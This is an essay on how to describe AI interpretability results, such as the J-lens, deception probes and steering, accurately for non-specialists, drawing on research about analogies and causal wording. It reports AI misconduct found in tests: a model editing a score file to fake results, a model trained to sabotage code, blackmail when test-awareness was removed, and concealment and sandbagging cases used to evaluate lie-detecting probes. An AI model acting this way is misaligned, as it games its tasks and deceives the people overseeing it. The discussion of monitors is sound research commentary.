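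Nanda's team found that what the J-lens can show depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. On ambiguous lines, such as a sentence that turns out to be the start of a poem, the J-lens displayed tokens meaning "what does it mean". Pushing against these tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations that the J-lens can't display.

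The phrase also implies that the words are on a single mind. In their commentary, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI accept that some representations are available for reporting and reasoning, but they are not convinced that these form one connected stream in which earlier contents influence what enters next. Different representations could become available through separate mechanisms, and the J-lens might group them together only because they all make words more likely.

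In everyday use, having something on your mind implies experiencing it. Anthropic says its experiments don't show that Claude has experiences. Its claim is about access consciousness, which means information is available for reporting, reasoning and guiding action, whether or not anything is felt. The company drew on global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many specialised parts of the brain can read.

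Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark, but they list several differences from the brain. The J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else, rather than dedicated neurons. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate in loops, whereas a model's activations pass through the layers once for each token. About 25 patterns can be active in the J-space at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Many of the 25 overlap, however, so the number of separate ideas may be closer to six. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

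Dehaene and Naccache think consciousness is nothing more than information entering the workspace, and they expect the supposedly separate problem of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing in enough detail. It would therefore be wrong to cite them as saying that only real feeling is missing. Butlin and his co-authors think the matter is less simple. In their view, the results should modestly raise our estimate of the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain. A journalist who writes that neuroscientists say Claude is conscious, or that they say it is not, would be misreporting both groups.

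Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* makes clear that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything", but it calls the J-space "a separate area" that Claude uses to plan. That suggests a room in a building or a region on a brain scan, when the J-space is spread over the same units as the rest of the model's activity. The headline also suggests that Claude created the space deliberately, though it emerged during training.

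Mint begins its report with a prompt for Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply". Claude wrote the five numbers, while the J-lens displayed words such as "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". "Halfway" and "done" are better evidence that Claude keeps track of something it doesn't write down, since they describe its progress through the count. We would expect words about introspection from any model that had processed the instruction, whether or not it was introspecting.

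Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), which reports on Cammarata's essay, handles both problems well. It puts "thought" in quotation marks and explains that the word doesn't imply consciousness or human experience. It also explains why researchers learned more from boosting the Golden Gate Bridge feature than from observing that it was active when the bridge came up.

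### From thoughts to intentions

In a video quoted by Axios, Anthropic presents the J-lens as a way to find "what Claude is thinking, but not telling us". This is close to the promise of a lie detector, and it depends heavily on reverse inference.

During a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score instead. The word "realistic" was active when the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" was active as it typed the false values. Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the data to look plausible. That may be right, but "realistic" could also describe the values without revealing any purpose, and "manipulation" is an ordinary term for processing data. The edit itself is much stronger evidence of misconduct than either word.

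In another example, researchers trained a model to sabotage code. At the start of its ordinary coding answers, its J-space contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The unmodified model's J-space contained no similar words, which makes it likelier that the sabotage model's words reflect its training. Nanda accepts that this shows the J-lens can find something interesting, but he suspects that using it to monitor for hidden deception would produce many false positives.

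The researchers could also test whether the words affected the model's behaviour. In the blackmail scenario from the previous section, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fake" and "fictional" in its J-space before it wrote anything, and according to Anthropic, the model never blackmailed the executive. After researchers removed the patterns associated with being tested, it sometimes did. Anthropic suggests that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

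Nanda suggests that removing the patterns may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "fake" in its answer. A model that has written that a scenario is fake will probably act differently from one that hasn't. He still expects some real effect, because the original model didn't blackmail anyone even when it never mentioned a test. Repeating the ablation and comparing only answers that don't mention testing would help separate the two explanations.

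### What would a lie detector detect?

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating, and an examiner infers from these whether the person is lying. The name "lie detector" wrongly suggests that the device detects lies directly. The name is misleading for a probe too, because a probe detects whatever distinguished the two groups of texts that researchers used to train it.

Suppose a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may have learned the wrong answer, be writing dialogue for an ill-informed character, or be following an instruction to give a false answer. It may also represent Canberra as the capital but write "Sydney" to mislead the user. The sentence is false in all four cases, but only the last is clearly a lie. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones would ideally respond the same way to all of them.

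The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised two early methods in 2023, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. One trained a probe on statements labelled true or false. Probes that had learned from plain statements such as "Paris is a city in France" often failed on negated ones such as "Paris is not a city in France". The other method used no labels and looked for a score that behaves like a probability of truth, so that

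p(statement) + p(negation) = 1

Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that truth is not the only property that fits this rule. A score for whether an encyclopedia would agree with the statement would also fit, and it would differ from a score for truth exactly where the encyclopedia is wrong.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler traced much of the trouble with negation to a second direction that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. They partly fixed the problem by building a probe that takes this direction into account, but its better accuracy doesn't show what the probe is measuring.

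More recent probes are designed to detect deception itself. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using examples of honest and deceptive answers. They tested the probes in situations where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of unrelated chats, the probes caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

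Two other papers from 2025 explain why such figures may not hold in ordinary use. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued that researchers don't have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, because the label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do. *Liars' Bench*, a large collection of test cases, showed that existing detectors systematically miss certain kinds of lies, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal whether the model lied.

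By 2026, auditors had more tools but no agreed lie detector. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to detect lies with features from sparse autoencoders have generally done no better than simpler methods. Anthropic gave the J-lens to an automated auditing program. Nanda judged that the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and about as well as another recent method in some settings, but much worse at finding cases where a model cheated to get a higher score. He recommends using it early in an investigation to find possible explanations, which other evidence must then confirm.

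### A hundred lies in a million conversations

Most of a detector's alarms can be false even if the detector is very accurate. Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 conversations, and 100 of them are deceptive. Its probe catches 95% of the deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. These rates are invented but close to those in the Apollo tests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
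|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,094 flagged conversations, 95 are deceptive, or about one in 106. The model in a flagged conversation is therefore almost certainly not deceiving anyone. Headlines that call such a probe "95% accurate" would lead most readers to assume that a flagged conversation is almost certainly deceptive.

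This happens for the same reason as with Broca's area. The rarer the condition, the less a positive result proves. If 100,000 of the million conversations were deceptive, the same probe would raise 95,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of alarms would be correct. The US National Research Council made a similar calculation for polygraphs in 2003. In its example, a test that catches 8 of the 10 spies among 10,000 employees also flags 1,598 people who aren't spies.

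The probe in the table is still useful because it cuts the number of conversations to check by a factor of about 100 and misses only five of the deceptive ones. If a second test with the same rates examined the flagged conversations, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain, so nearly half the alarms would be correct. That assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same activations. A conversation about fraud, or about a novel with a dishonest narrator, could easily trigger false alarms in both. For the same reason, a false-alarm rate measured on chats unrelated to deception probably underestimates the rate on a service where people discuss crime, poker or fiction.

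A smoke alarm is a better comparison than a lie detector for this kind of monitoring. People expect it to go off for burnt toast, know that silence doesn't prove there is no fire, and go and look when it sounds. But while taking the battery out of an alarm doesn't affect the fire, removing the signal from a model can change its behaviour, and not always for the better, as Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe.

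## What do non-specialists take from an analogy or a causal phrase?

Anyone who prefers a smoke alarm to a lie detector as a comparison is assuming that readers draw the conclusions an analogy suggests. Psychologists have tested this assumption with people learning about electricity, the heart and crime. Others have tested how readers and journalists respond to causal wording in health news. The difference between a correlation and a cause in that news resembles the difference between reading a signal in a model and changing it.

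### Electricity as water or as a crowd

Gentner's theory implies that people who understand the same thing through different analogies should make different mistakes. Two experiments on electric circuits, published in 1983, tested this.

Many people think of electric current as flowing water. The battery is then a pump or a reservoir, and a resistor, which limits the current, is a narrow stretch of pipe. Others picture a crowd moving along a corridor, with the resistor as a gate. In both pictures, a stronger push increases the flow and a narrower passage reduces it, as in a real circuit.

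The water and crowd analogies lead to different predictions once a circuit has two resistors or two batteries. Two identical resistors side by side let through more current than one. People who imagine water tend to think of two obstacles and expect less current, whereas people who imagine a crowd can see that two gates let more people through than one. For batteries, water should be the better guide, since a crowd has no obvious equivalent to a reservoir. Two batteries side by side produce no more current than one, just as two reservoirs side by side produce no more pressure than one, because the water is no higher.

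In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students who knew little physics compared circuits like these with a simple one, then reported how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured flowing water, and eight had pictured moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did better on resistors. But the students had chosen their own analogies, so the groups could have differed in other ways.

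In the second experiment, the researchers taught 18 students one analogy each. Seven learned about mice running through gates, six about water driven by a pump and five about water from a reservoir. When asked about two resistors side by side, the mouse group said in 93% of its answers that the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups. This scoring accepted "equal" as well as the correct answer, "greater". On a stricter measure, the mouse group was right 71% of the time, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, but these differences were not statistically significant.

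The reservoir group also did no better than the others on batteries. When the researchers asked the students about water itself, only 35% of the reservoir group's answers about flow rate were correct, so these students had little correct knowledge of reservoirs to apply to batteries. Comparing a model to a thermostat could fail in the same way, because someone who thinks a higher setting heats a room faster would apply that mistake to the model.

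Analogies also have benefits that a literal explanation may lack. *Use of Analogy in Learning Scientific Concepts*, by Donnelly and McDaniel, reports four experiments in which people answered questions about basic details more accurately after a literal explanation, but did better on questions that required an inference after an analogy. This fits the electricity results, in which the analogy mattered most when students had to work out something they hadn't been told. Because people draw inferences from an analogy, a misleading one can do more harm than a misleading detail.

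### Mistakes that survive a warning

*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes errors that medical students made because of analogies. For instance, teachers often compare blood vessels to household pipes. In a rigid pipe with a steady flow, the main obstacle is how narrow the pipe is. But blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, which creates two further kinds of opposition to the flow.

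The students knew that blood vessels stretch, and most had learned about all three kinds of opposition, but many ignored the other two kinds or reinterpreted them as effects of narrowness. For example, they thought a vessel's stretchiness mattered only because it could change the vessel's width. They had rejected the false part of the analogy but still reasoned as if it were true. A reader could likewise know that a model contains no dials and still assume that reading a representation more accurately gives more control over it.

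In another of their examples, medical students often compare a failing heart to an overstretched balloon, since both are enlarged. The balloon describes how the heart looks but not why it fails, so the students fill in a cause themselves and conclude that the stretching makes the heart fail. In fact, the heart enlarges in response to failing. Saying that part of a model "lights up" leaves a similar gap, because it describes activity that accompanies a task and leaves the reader to guess what the activity does.

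According to Spiro and colleagues, telling students where an analogy is wrong is not enough, because over time they tend to remember the analogy and forget the warning. They suggest adding other analogies that cover what the first gets wrong or leaves out. A rowing crew, for instance, illustrates how many small units in a muscle fibre pull together, but it wrongly suggests that they pull in time with each other, and it leaves out that a fibre becomes thinner as it lengthens. In the same way, the analogy of a car whose driver never looks at the speedometer corrects a mistake that the mind-reader story encourages.

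These examples come from open-ended discussions with students, some of which were about other topics, not from a controlled comparison. They show that even advanced students make these errors, but not how many errors the students would have avoided without the analogy.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

An analogy might also influence what people want to do about a problem. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky tested this in 2011 in *Metaphors We Think With*. They first asked 28 people to imagine either a virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one, and to describe the best solution. Everyone who imagined the virus suggested finding its source and stopping its spread, while those who imagined the beast all suggested capturing it and killing or caging it.

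Other participants read a text about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read a version that called crime a beast, and others read one that called it a virus. Both groups mostly proposed stronger law enforcement, but the beast group did so more often. The effect also appeared when the two texts differed by only one word. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a later set of four experiments, found the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read. Participants rarely named the metaphor as an influence.

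Other researchers have questioned this effect. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* added a version of the text with no metaphor and found that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, with no detectable difference between versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) responded with three surveys and two new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They found that public opinion about crime had shifted since the earlier research, so the proposed solutions needed new ratings. They also found that the metaphor still had an effect.

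A single metaphor therefore seems to have at most a modest influence on policy views, and researchers don't always detect it. These experiments are weak grounds for predicting that calling a probe a lie detector will change which AI laws people support. But most people already understand what crime is and have opinions about it. Most people don't know what a direction in a model's activations is, so they may depend more on the analogy, like the students who were learning about circuits.

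### Does a picture of a brain make a claim more convincing?

Comparing interpretability to brain scans raises the related worry that brain images make research seem more solid than it is. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel gave students short articles about neuroscience findings, some based on poor reasoning. One argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics activate the same part of the brain. The students rated the reasoning more highly when an article had a brain image than when it had a bar chart or no picture.

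Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on this result but could not reproduce it. In 2013 they reported ten experiments with nearly 2,000 participants. When they combined their data with the original data, the image had little or no effect. Their much larger sample makes it unlikely that a brain image by itself greatly increases people's belief in a claim.

These results don show whether the words are harmless. Both teams tested the effect of placing a picture next to an article. A journalist who writes that a model's "deception centre lit up" is making a claim about what the activity means, and a reader could believe that claim even if the picture had no effect on them.

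### Readers recognise three grades of cause

Health journalists often have to describe a correlation without implying a cause. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants read headlines such as "being breast fed makes children behave better" and rated or ranked them by how far one thing caused the other. Their answers fell into three grades. The last column of the table applies the headlines' phrases to a feature in a model.

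| How causal readers found it | Phrases | Example about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Most | "makes", "increases" | This feature increases deception. |
| Less | "can make", "can increase" | This feature can increase deception. |
| Least | "might cause", "linked", "associated with" | This feature is linked to deception. |

Readers did not consistently distinguish between the phrases in the last row, though they differ in meaning. "Might cause" means that one thing may cause another, while "associated with" means only that the two occur together. A researcher who has trained a probe but has not edited the model may write "linked to deception" to avoid a causal claim, but many readers will take it to mean roughly "might cause deception".

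Readers treat "can" as a separate level of causal strength, which matters when describing steering results. Anthropic's statement that emotion representations "can" play a causal role should sound weaker to readers than a statement that the representations do play one.

Ranking headlines side by side draws attention to small differences in wording that someone reading a single article may not notice. In *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024) gave each student in an introductory statistics course at an American university only one kind of wording. At the start of the semester, 661 students read about four invented studies, including one on vaping and anxiety. Near the end, 473 answered a second survey with four new topics.

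In the vaping example, the two strongest of the six wordings were that vaping "caused" or "led to" an increase in anxiety. In two others, vaping was "associated with" an increased level or higher levels of anxiety. The last two included only the finding that students who vaped were more anxious, followed by another explanation, that anxious students may be more likely to start vaping. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that vaping had made people more anxious.

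The largest effect of the wording was only about seven points. In the first survey, students who read "caused" were not noticeably more confident than those who read "associated", and those who read the alternative explanation were less confident. In the second survey, "caused" increased confidence somewhat, but the milder wordings differed little. Because the topics had changed between surveys, the researchers could not tell whether the statistics course was responsible for the difference in results.

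The topic mattered more than the wording. In the first survey, students were more willing to believe that vaping causes anxiety than that yoga prevents falls among older people. Hill and colleagues suggest that students may have relied more on their existing beliefs than on the evidence they were given.

Many people infer causes even from descriptions that contain no causal wording. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues told participants that students who often ate breakfast had better grades than those who did not. Depending on whether and how the researchers also charted the data, 67 to 76% of participants agreed with causal statements, such as that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often. About 85% agreed with the correct statement that eating breakfast often and having better grades go together. In 2015, Bleske-Rechek and colleagues asked people in restaurants to interpret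 experiments or surveys. People drew causal conclusions as often from the surveys (63%) as from the experiments.

Avoiding the word "cause" therefore gives a writer limited protection. Offering an alternative explanation may help more, because it gives the reader something else to believe. In one classroom study, 97 advanced psychology students completed a worksheet about a finding that 84% of top-paid workers had taken a second algebra course at school. Twenty American states had raised their graduation requirements in response to the finding. The worksheet prompted the students to think of other reasons for the pattern. Afterwards, and still a week later, they criticised unjustified causal claims more often and suggested more alternatives. All the students completed the worksheet, so practice with the questions may account for some of the improvement.

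### One sentence that explains why

Writers often report a correlation and then suggest a likely reason for it. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* (Myint et al., 2018) tested how this affects readers, using a quiz in a large online course on data analysis. The students had recently learned the difference between an inferential analysis, which describes an association in a population, and a causal one, which shows what would happen if something changed.

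In the quiz, researchers found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer in a random sample and claimed that the two were related in the wider population. Half of the students, chosen at random, also read an extra sentence saying the researchers thought this was because cigarette smoke contains substances that make lung cells cancerous. That sentence reported no new data, so the correct answer was "inferential" for both groups.

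In the first course, 20,257 students answered the question. The online platform could show only four answers at a time, so different students saw different sets. The table gives the results for those whose options were inferential, causal, predictive and mechanistic.

| Course | Number of students | Chose "causal" without the explanation | Chose "causal" with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | 5,088 | 16.6% | 31.8% |
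| October 2013 | 437 | 14.3% | 34.2% |

Adding one sentence of explanation roughly doubled the share of students who mistook a correlational analysis for a causal one. The other sets of answer choices that included "causal" gave similar results. When "causal" was not an option, the explanation still lowered the share of correct answers in the first course from 88.2% to 80.9%.

The example probably exaggerates the effect, because most of the students would have known that smoking causes lung cancer. Myint et al. expect a less familiar example would have produced a smaller difference. They also measured how students classified the analysis, not whether the students believed that smoking causes cancer. A student could have chosen "causal" because the added sentence described a cause, without thinking that the data had proved it.

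Still, articles about interpretability contain many explanations of this kind. Suppose a probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model will give a false answer. An article might add that the model probably represents the truth first and then decides whether to conceal it. That may be a reasonable guess, but it treats the signal the probe reads as part of what causes the answer, even though nobody has edited the signal to test this. Researchers can hardly avoid explaining their results. Myint et al. suggest testing whether a warning right after the explanation would help, and don't recommend leaving the explanation out.

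### From press releases to news

Most people read about research in the news, not in papers, so the wording has to stay accurate through at least one rewrite. In 2014, Sumner and colleagues studied 462 press releases and found exaggerated causal claims in a third of them, which suggested that journalists were often repeating exaggerations rather than inventing them. Adams, Challenger and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), to test whether better press releases would lead to better news.

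Nine British press offices sent researchers 312 press releases about health research before publishing them. The researchers randomly divided the releases into four groups.

- For 64 press releases, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence.
- For 79, they suggested a sentence about whether the study could show a cause.
- For 80, they suggested both.
- For the other 89, they suggested only an irrelevant synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage".

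The researchers matched the wording to the evidence, which did not always make it more cautious. They suggested "may increase" or "is associated with" for an observational study, and suggested or kept "increases" or "can increase" for an experiment. The sentence about causes also depended on the type of study. After an observational study, it was a caveat, for example that the study could not show that drinking wine had caused the increased cancer risk. After a randomised trial, it explained that such trials are among the best ways to show a cause.

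The press offices could ignore the suggestions, and often did. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories about the studies and coded them without knowing which group each came from. They compared the stories by randomly assigned group, regardless of whether the press offices had followed the suggestions, and again by what the published press releases contained.

| Content of the news stories | Random groups, with and without suggestions | Published press releases, with and without the wording |
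|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Statement about whether the study could show a cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

In the middle column, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it came from the press releases where the researchers had suggested both changes. The differences in the last column are much larger, but they are correlations. An office that writes careful press releases might also promote research that journalists find easier to report accurately. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this but point out an obvious way for press releases to affect the news, since journalists read them.

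The random comparison was weak partly because the press offices had already become more careful. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of their press releases on observational studies contained an explicit caveat, but over 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial had one before anyone suggested changes. The offices also rejected many suggestions, including more than half of those for headlines. As a result, 76% of the headlines on observational studies were cautious in the groups that received suggestions for claims, compared with 70% in the groups that did not. Such a small difference in the press releases was unlikely to have made a large difference to the news.

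The trial's results are more reassuring about the common fear that careful press releases attract less coverage. In the random comparison, 55% of press releases led to news whether or not the researchers had tried to improve their claims. For statements about causes, the figures were 53% with suggestions and 56% without, not a significant difference. Press releases that contained a statement about causes led to news more often than those that did not (66% versus 52%), though this too is a correlation.

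Even when a press release included a caveat about causes, four out of five news stories left it out. The headline and main claim were much more likely to reach readers in the form the press office chose, so writers cannot rely on a caveat to correct them.

*Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in 98 press releases about correlational research in which the journal article had not made a causal claim. When the press release overstated the evidence, 69% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 16% when it did not.

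The share of overstated press releases fell from 28% in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015, after the study by Sumner and colleagues had received wide attention. The share of overstated news stories fell from 30% to 20%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues worked out what to expect if about 70% of the stories based on overstated press releases, and 15% of the others, were themselves overstated:

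2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% = 30%

2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% = 22%

Halving the number of overstated press releases would lower the share of overstated news by only about eight percentage points, because some journalists also overstate careful press releases. The Transmitter's essay on emotions similarly overstated Anthropic's careful account of the "desperate" vector.

Overstatement can also begin in the journal article, before the press office is involved. Bratton and colleagues examined 168 journal articles based on correlational evidence, and about 40% of them made a causal claim.

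### Do caveats bore readers?

Only 14% of 428 health press releases issued by major British universities and journals in 2011 contained a suitable caveat. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) suspected that writers leave caveats out because they expect readers to find them confusing or dull. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* reports four experiments that tested whether readers do.

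In the first, 164 people recruited online each read nine short science stories. Three stories had no caveat, three ended by saying that more research was needed, and three also gave a specific reason for caution. One story reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. The specific caveat was that the task was quite simple and did not capture every part of mind reading, psychologists' term for the ability to tell what another person is thinking or feeling. About half of the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, and the others rated how interesting the story was.

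In the first three experiments, readers thought the researchers were more cautious when a story had a caveat, but they found the story just as interesting and easy to understand. The fourth experiment was a mock newsroom in which journalism students decided which press releases to publish. Neither caveats nor qualifying words in the headlines affected how newsworthy the students found the releases. Students rarely mentioned the caveat when explaining why they had rejected a release.

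These results seem to conflict with Spiro and colleagues' observation that warnings about analogies don't last. The difference may be due to timing, since Bott and colleagues questioned people immediately after each story, whereas the medical students had learned their analogies earlier. Bott and colleagues also describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many participants still mentioned the cylinders when asked what had caused the fire.

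Readers can tell that researchers are cautious just from the tone of a sentence such as "more research is needed", but to correct an analogy they have to change how they already picture the finding. Saying that a probe is not really a lie detector might therefore make an article seem more careful without changing what readers expect the probe to do.

### How far do these results apply to AI?

None of these experiments used findings from inside an AI model. The evidence on wording probably carries over best, because it concerns ordinary English phrases. There is no obvious reason why "linked to" would suggest a cause in an article about vaping but not in one about a language model. Health writers also have to convey a similar distinction, since an observational study resembles a probe and a randomised trial resembles steering or ablation.

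The effect sizes are less likely to carry over. In Hill and colleagues' experiment, beliefs about the topic mattered more than the wording, and people bring strong beliefs about minds to articles about AI. Most readers already think desperation can drive a person to blackmail. If they read that a "desperate" representation was active before a model blackmailed someone, it may seem obvious to them that the representation caused the blackmail, however carefully the writer words it. A neutral label, such as a feature's number, might not have this effect, but readers would learn very little from it.

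Interpretability news also reaches readers by a different route. The trial involved British press offices and peer-reviewed health research. News about interpretability often comes from a company's post about its own model, and most of the papers are preprints. Journalists may treat these sources with more suspicion than a university press release, or depend on them more because the subject is harder to check.

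Finally, the health experiments tested only whether readers can tell a correlation from a cause. To understand steering and ablation results, readers must also distinguish what can produce a behaviour from what the behaviour depends on. Installing Che and Li's direction in Llama produced refusals, but removing it hardly prevented them, so a headline stating that it "causes" refusals would be only partly right. Readers who could distinguish "causes" from "is linked to" would still not know which kind of cause the researchers had found.

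## How can a researcher say that a signal is informative without implying control?

A researcher has to decide whether the experiment showed a correlation or a cause, and how strong a claim the evidence supports, before choosing a verb or an analogy to describe the result.

### Four grades of claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies claims about models using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of questions about causes. The lowest rung is association, or whether two things go together. The middle rung is intervention, or whether changing one thing changes the other. The top rung covers counterfactual questions about a single case, such as whether this patient would have recovered without the drug. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

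The main example is a model that refuses some requests. If its activations predict refusals, researchers can say that the activations carry information about refusal. If editing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the edit has this effect on the requests they tested. Counterfactual claims, about what the model would have done if one thing had been different, are harder to support. Researchers can run the model again on the same text to see what the edit does, which a doctor cannot do with a patient, but the edit may change more than the one thing they meant to change.

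The table below adapts this scheme for people who write for non-specialists. Its sample sentences describe an imaginary signal that is stronger when a request is harmful.

| Claim | Evidence required | Sentence the evidence permits | Verbs to avoid | Fitting analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can read the signal | A probe recovers the property from new texts and does better than a probe trained on random labels | "We can usually tell from the model's activations whether a request is harmful." | uses, knows, decides | A passenger reading the speedometer |
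| The signal predicts behaviour | Readings taken before the model answers predict what it does in new cases | "When this signal is strong, the model usually refuses." | drives, triggers, leads to | A smoke alarm |
| Pushing the signal changes behaviour | Steering has a larger effect than random pushes of the same size, and researchers report the side effects | "Strengthening this signal made the model refuse more often in our tests." | controls, governs, explains | Pushing a car by hand |
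| The model relies on the signal in ordinary use | Removing the signal, and copying its natural values between similar texts, both change the behaviour substantially, while matched edits elsewhere do not | "In the cases we tested, the model refused partly because of this signal." | determines, guarantees | A driver who watches the speedometer to stay under the limit |

Reading a signal and predicting behaviour from it are both associations, so Joshi and colleagues put them on the same rung. The table separates them because a signal could identify harmful requests perfectly and still predict poorly which ones the model refuses.

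The claim about ordinary use also differs from claims on Pearl's top rung, because it concerns what usually happens across many texts. Joshi and colleagues count ablation as an intervention but put the claim that a component is necessary on the top rung, which they think interpretability research rarely reaches. If several kinds of intervention agree, a researcher using the table can make the more modest claim that the model relies on the signal in the cases tested. Che and Li's tests, which installed and removed a representation's natural values, are a good example to follow.

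Researchers need to check each claim separately because the grades don't build on one another. Some function vectors steered models even though researchers could not find the answer with the logit lens. Removing the direction that tracked Gemma's remaining money had an effect, but increasing it did not.

### Why choosing the right verb is not enough

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated the claims using a written guide, and people checked some of its ratings. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported. Most of these claims were one rung above the evidence, as when researchers edited some components, saw the behaviour change, and called those components "the circuit" for a task, although another circuit might have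 done the same job. In 12.4% of all claims the gap was two rungs, typically because researchers had trained a probe to detect a property and wrote that the model "encodes" it.

These figures are rough. Seven language models rated the same claims with the same guide, and the share they rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven agreed on the strength of the wording in only about a third of cases. The guide also didn't count hedges, so "may encode" was treated as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader could interpret a claim, and that a mismatch doesn't make the finding wrong.

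Specialists also disagree about what the verbs mean. The rating guide puts "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *PatchLens* that observation shows what a model "represents" and intervention shows what it "uses", but the guide puts "represents" on the top rung too. Even Walsh and Barkett, whose paper separates reading from control, write that Gemma "encodes" the signal they found.

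Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018), in *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, sorted news reports from a German medical journal's website by their wording into five categories, from "neutral" to "unconditionally causal". But a single scale of causal strength can't distinguish a signal that can change the model's behaviour when strengthened from one the model relies on. It is safer to describe what the researchers did, for example "we trained a classifier to recognise harmful requests from the model's activations" or "we strengthened the signal, and the model refused more often". Readers can follow those sentences without knowing how specialists use "encodes".

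### A smoke alarm does not cause fires

A smoke alarm is useful even though it can't start or stop a fire. Its value depends on how often it sounds when there is a fire and how often it sounds when there isn't. A signal inside a model can be useful in the same way, even if altering it doesn't change the model's behavior.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2-2B-it that was active for 88% of the questions about invented things and for none of the questions about real ones. Boosting it by up to 50 times did not make the model refuse more often. The feature failed as a control, but an app could use it to put a warning beside answers about things that may not exist. The developers would need to test it on more questions first, because only 50 of the questions were about real things. If the feature gave false alarms on 5% of such questions, a test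 of 50 would still show none about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

A monitor has to work on cases unlike those its developers trained it on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the text users send to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes were a cost-effective safeguard, but those trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and training on long inputs cost over ten times as much. A steering experiment would not have revealed the failure on long inputs. Joshi and colleagues praise the study's wording because it makes claims about how well the probes detect such requests, not about how the model works.

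To support using a signal for monitoring, researchers should report the share of real cases it catches, the share of ordinary cases it wrongly flags, and how both rates change when the inputs change. The operator also needs an estimate of how common the behaviour is, because false alarms can outnumber true ones when it is rare. To justify using the same signal to change behaviour, researchers have to show that editing it has the intended effect, compare the result with random edits, and measure what else the edit changes.

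A direction that works well for reading a concept isn't necessarily the best one for steering, or vice versa. Sadeghi and Becker found a gap between the best directions for reading and for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for conflicting instructions, such as to write in the past or the present tense. The direction that best separated the two cases was not the best one to add when steering.

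Shafran and Geva found a trade-off between detecting a concept and steering a model with it. They restricted probes to the directions that most affect a model's output, which improved steering by a median of 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. But the restricted probes were slightly worse at detecting concepts, with a median accuracy of 90.4% versus 93.8%. Someone building a monitor would prefer the unrestricted probe, because directions that hardly affect the output still help it detect the concept.

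### Rewriting one result

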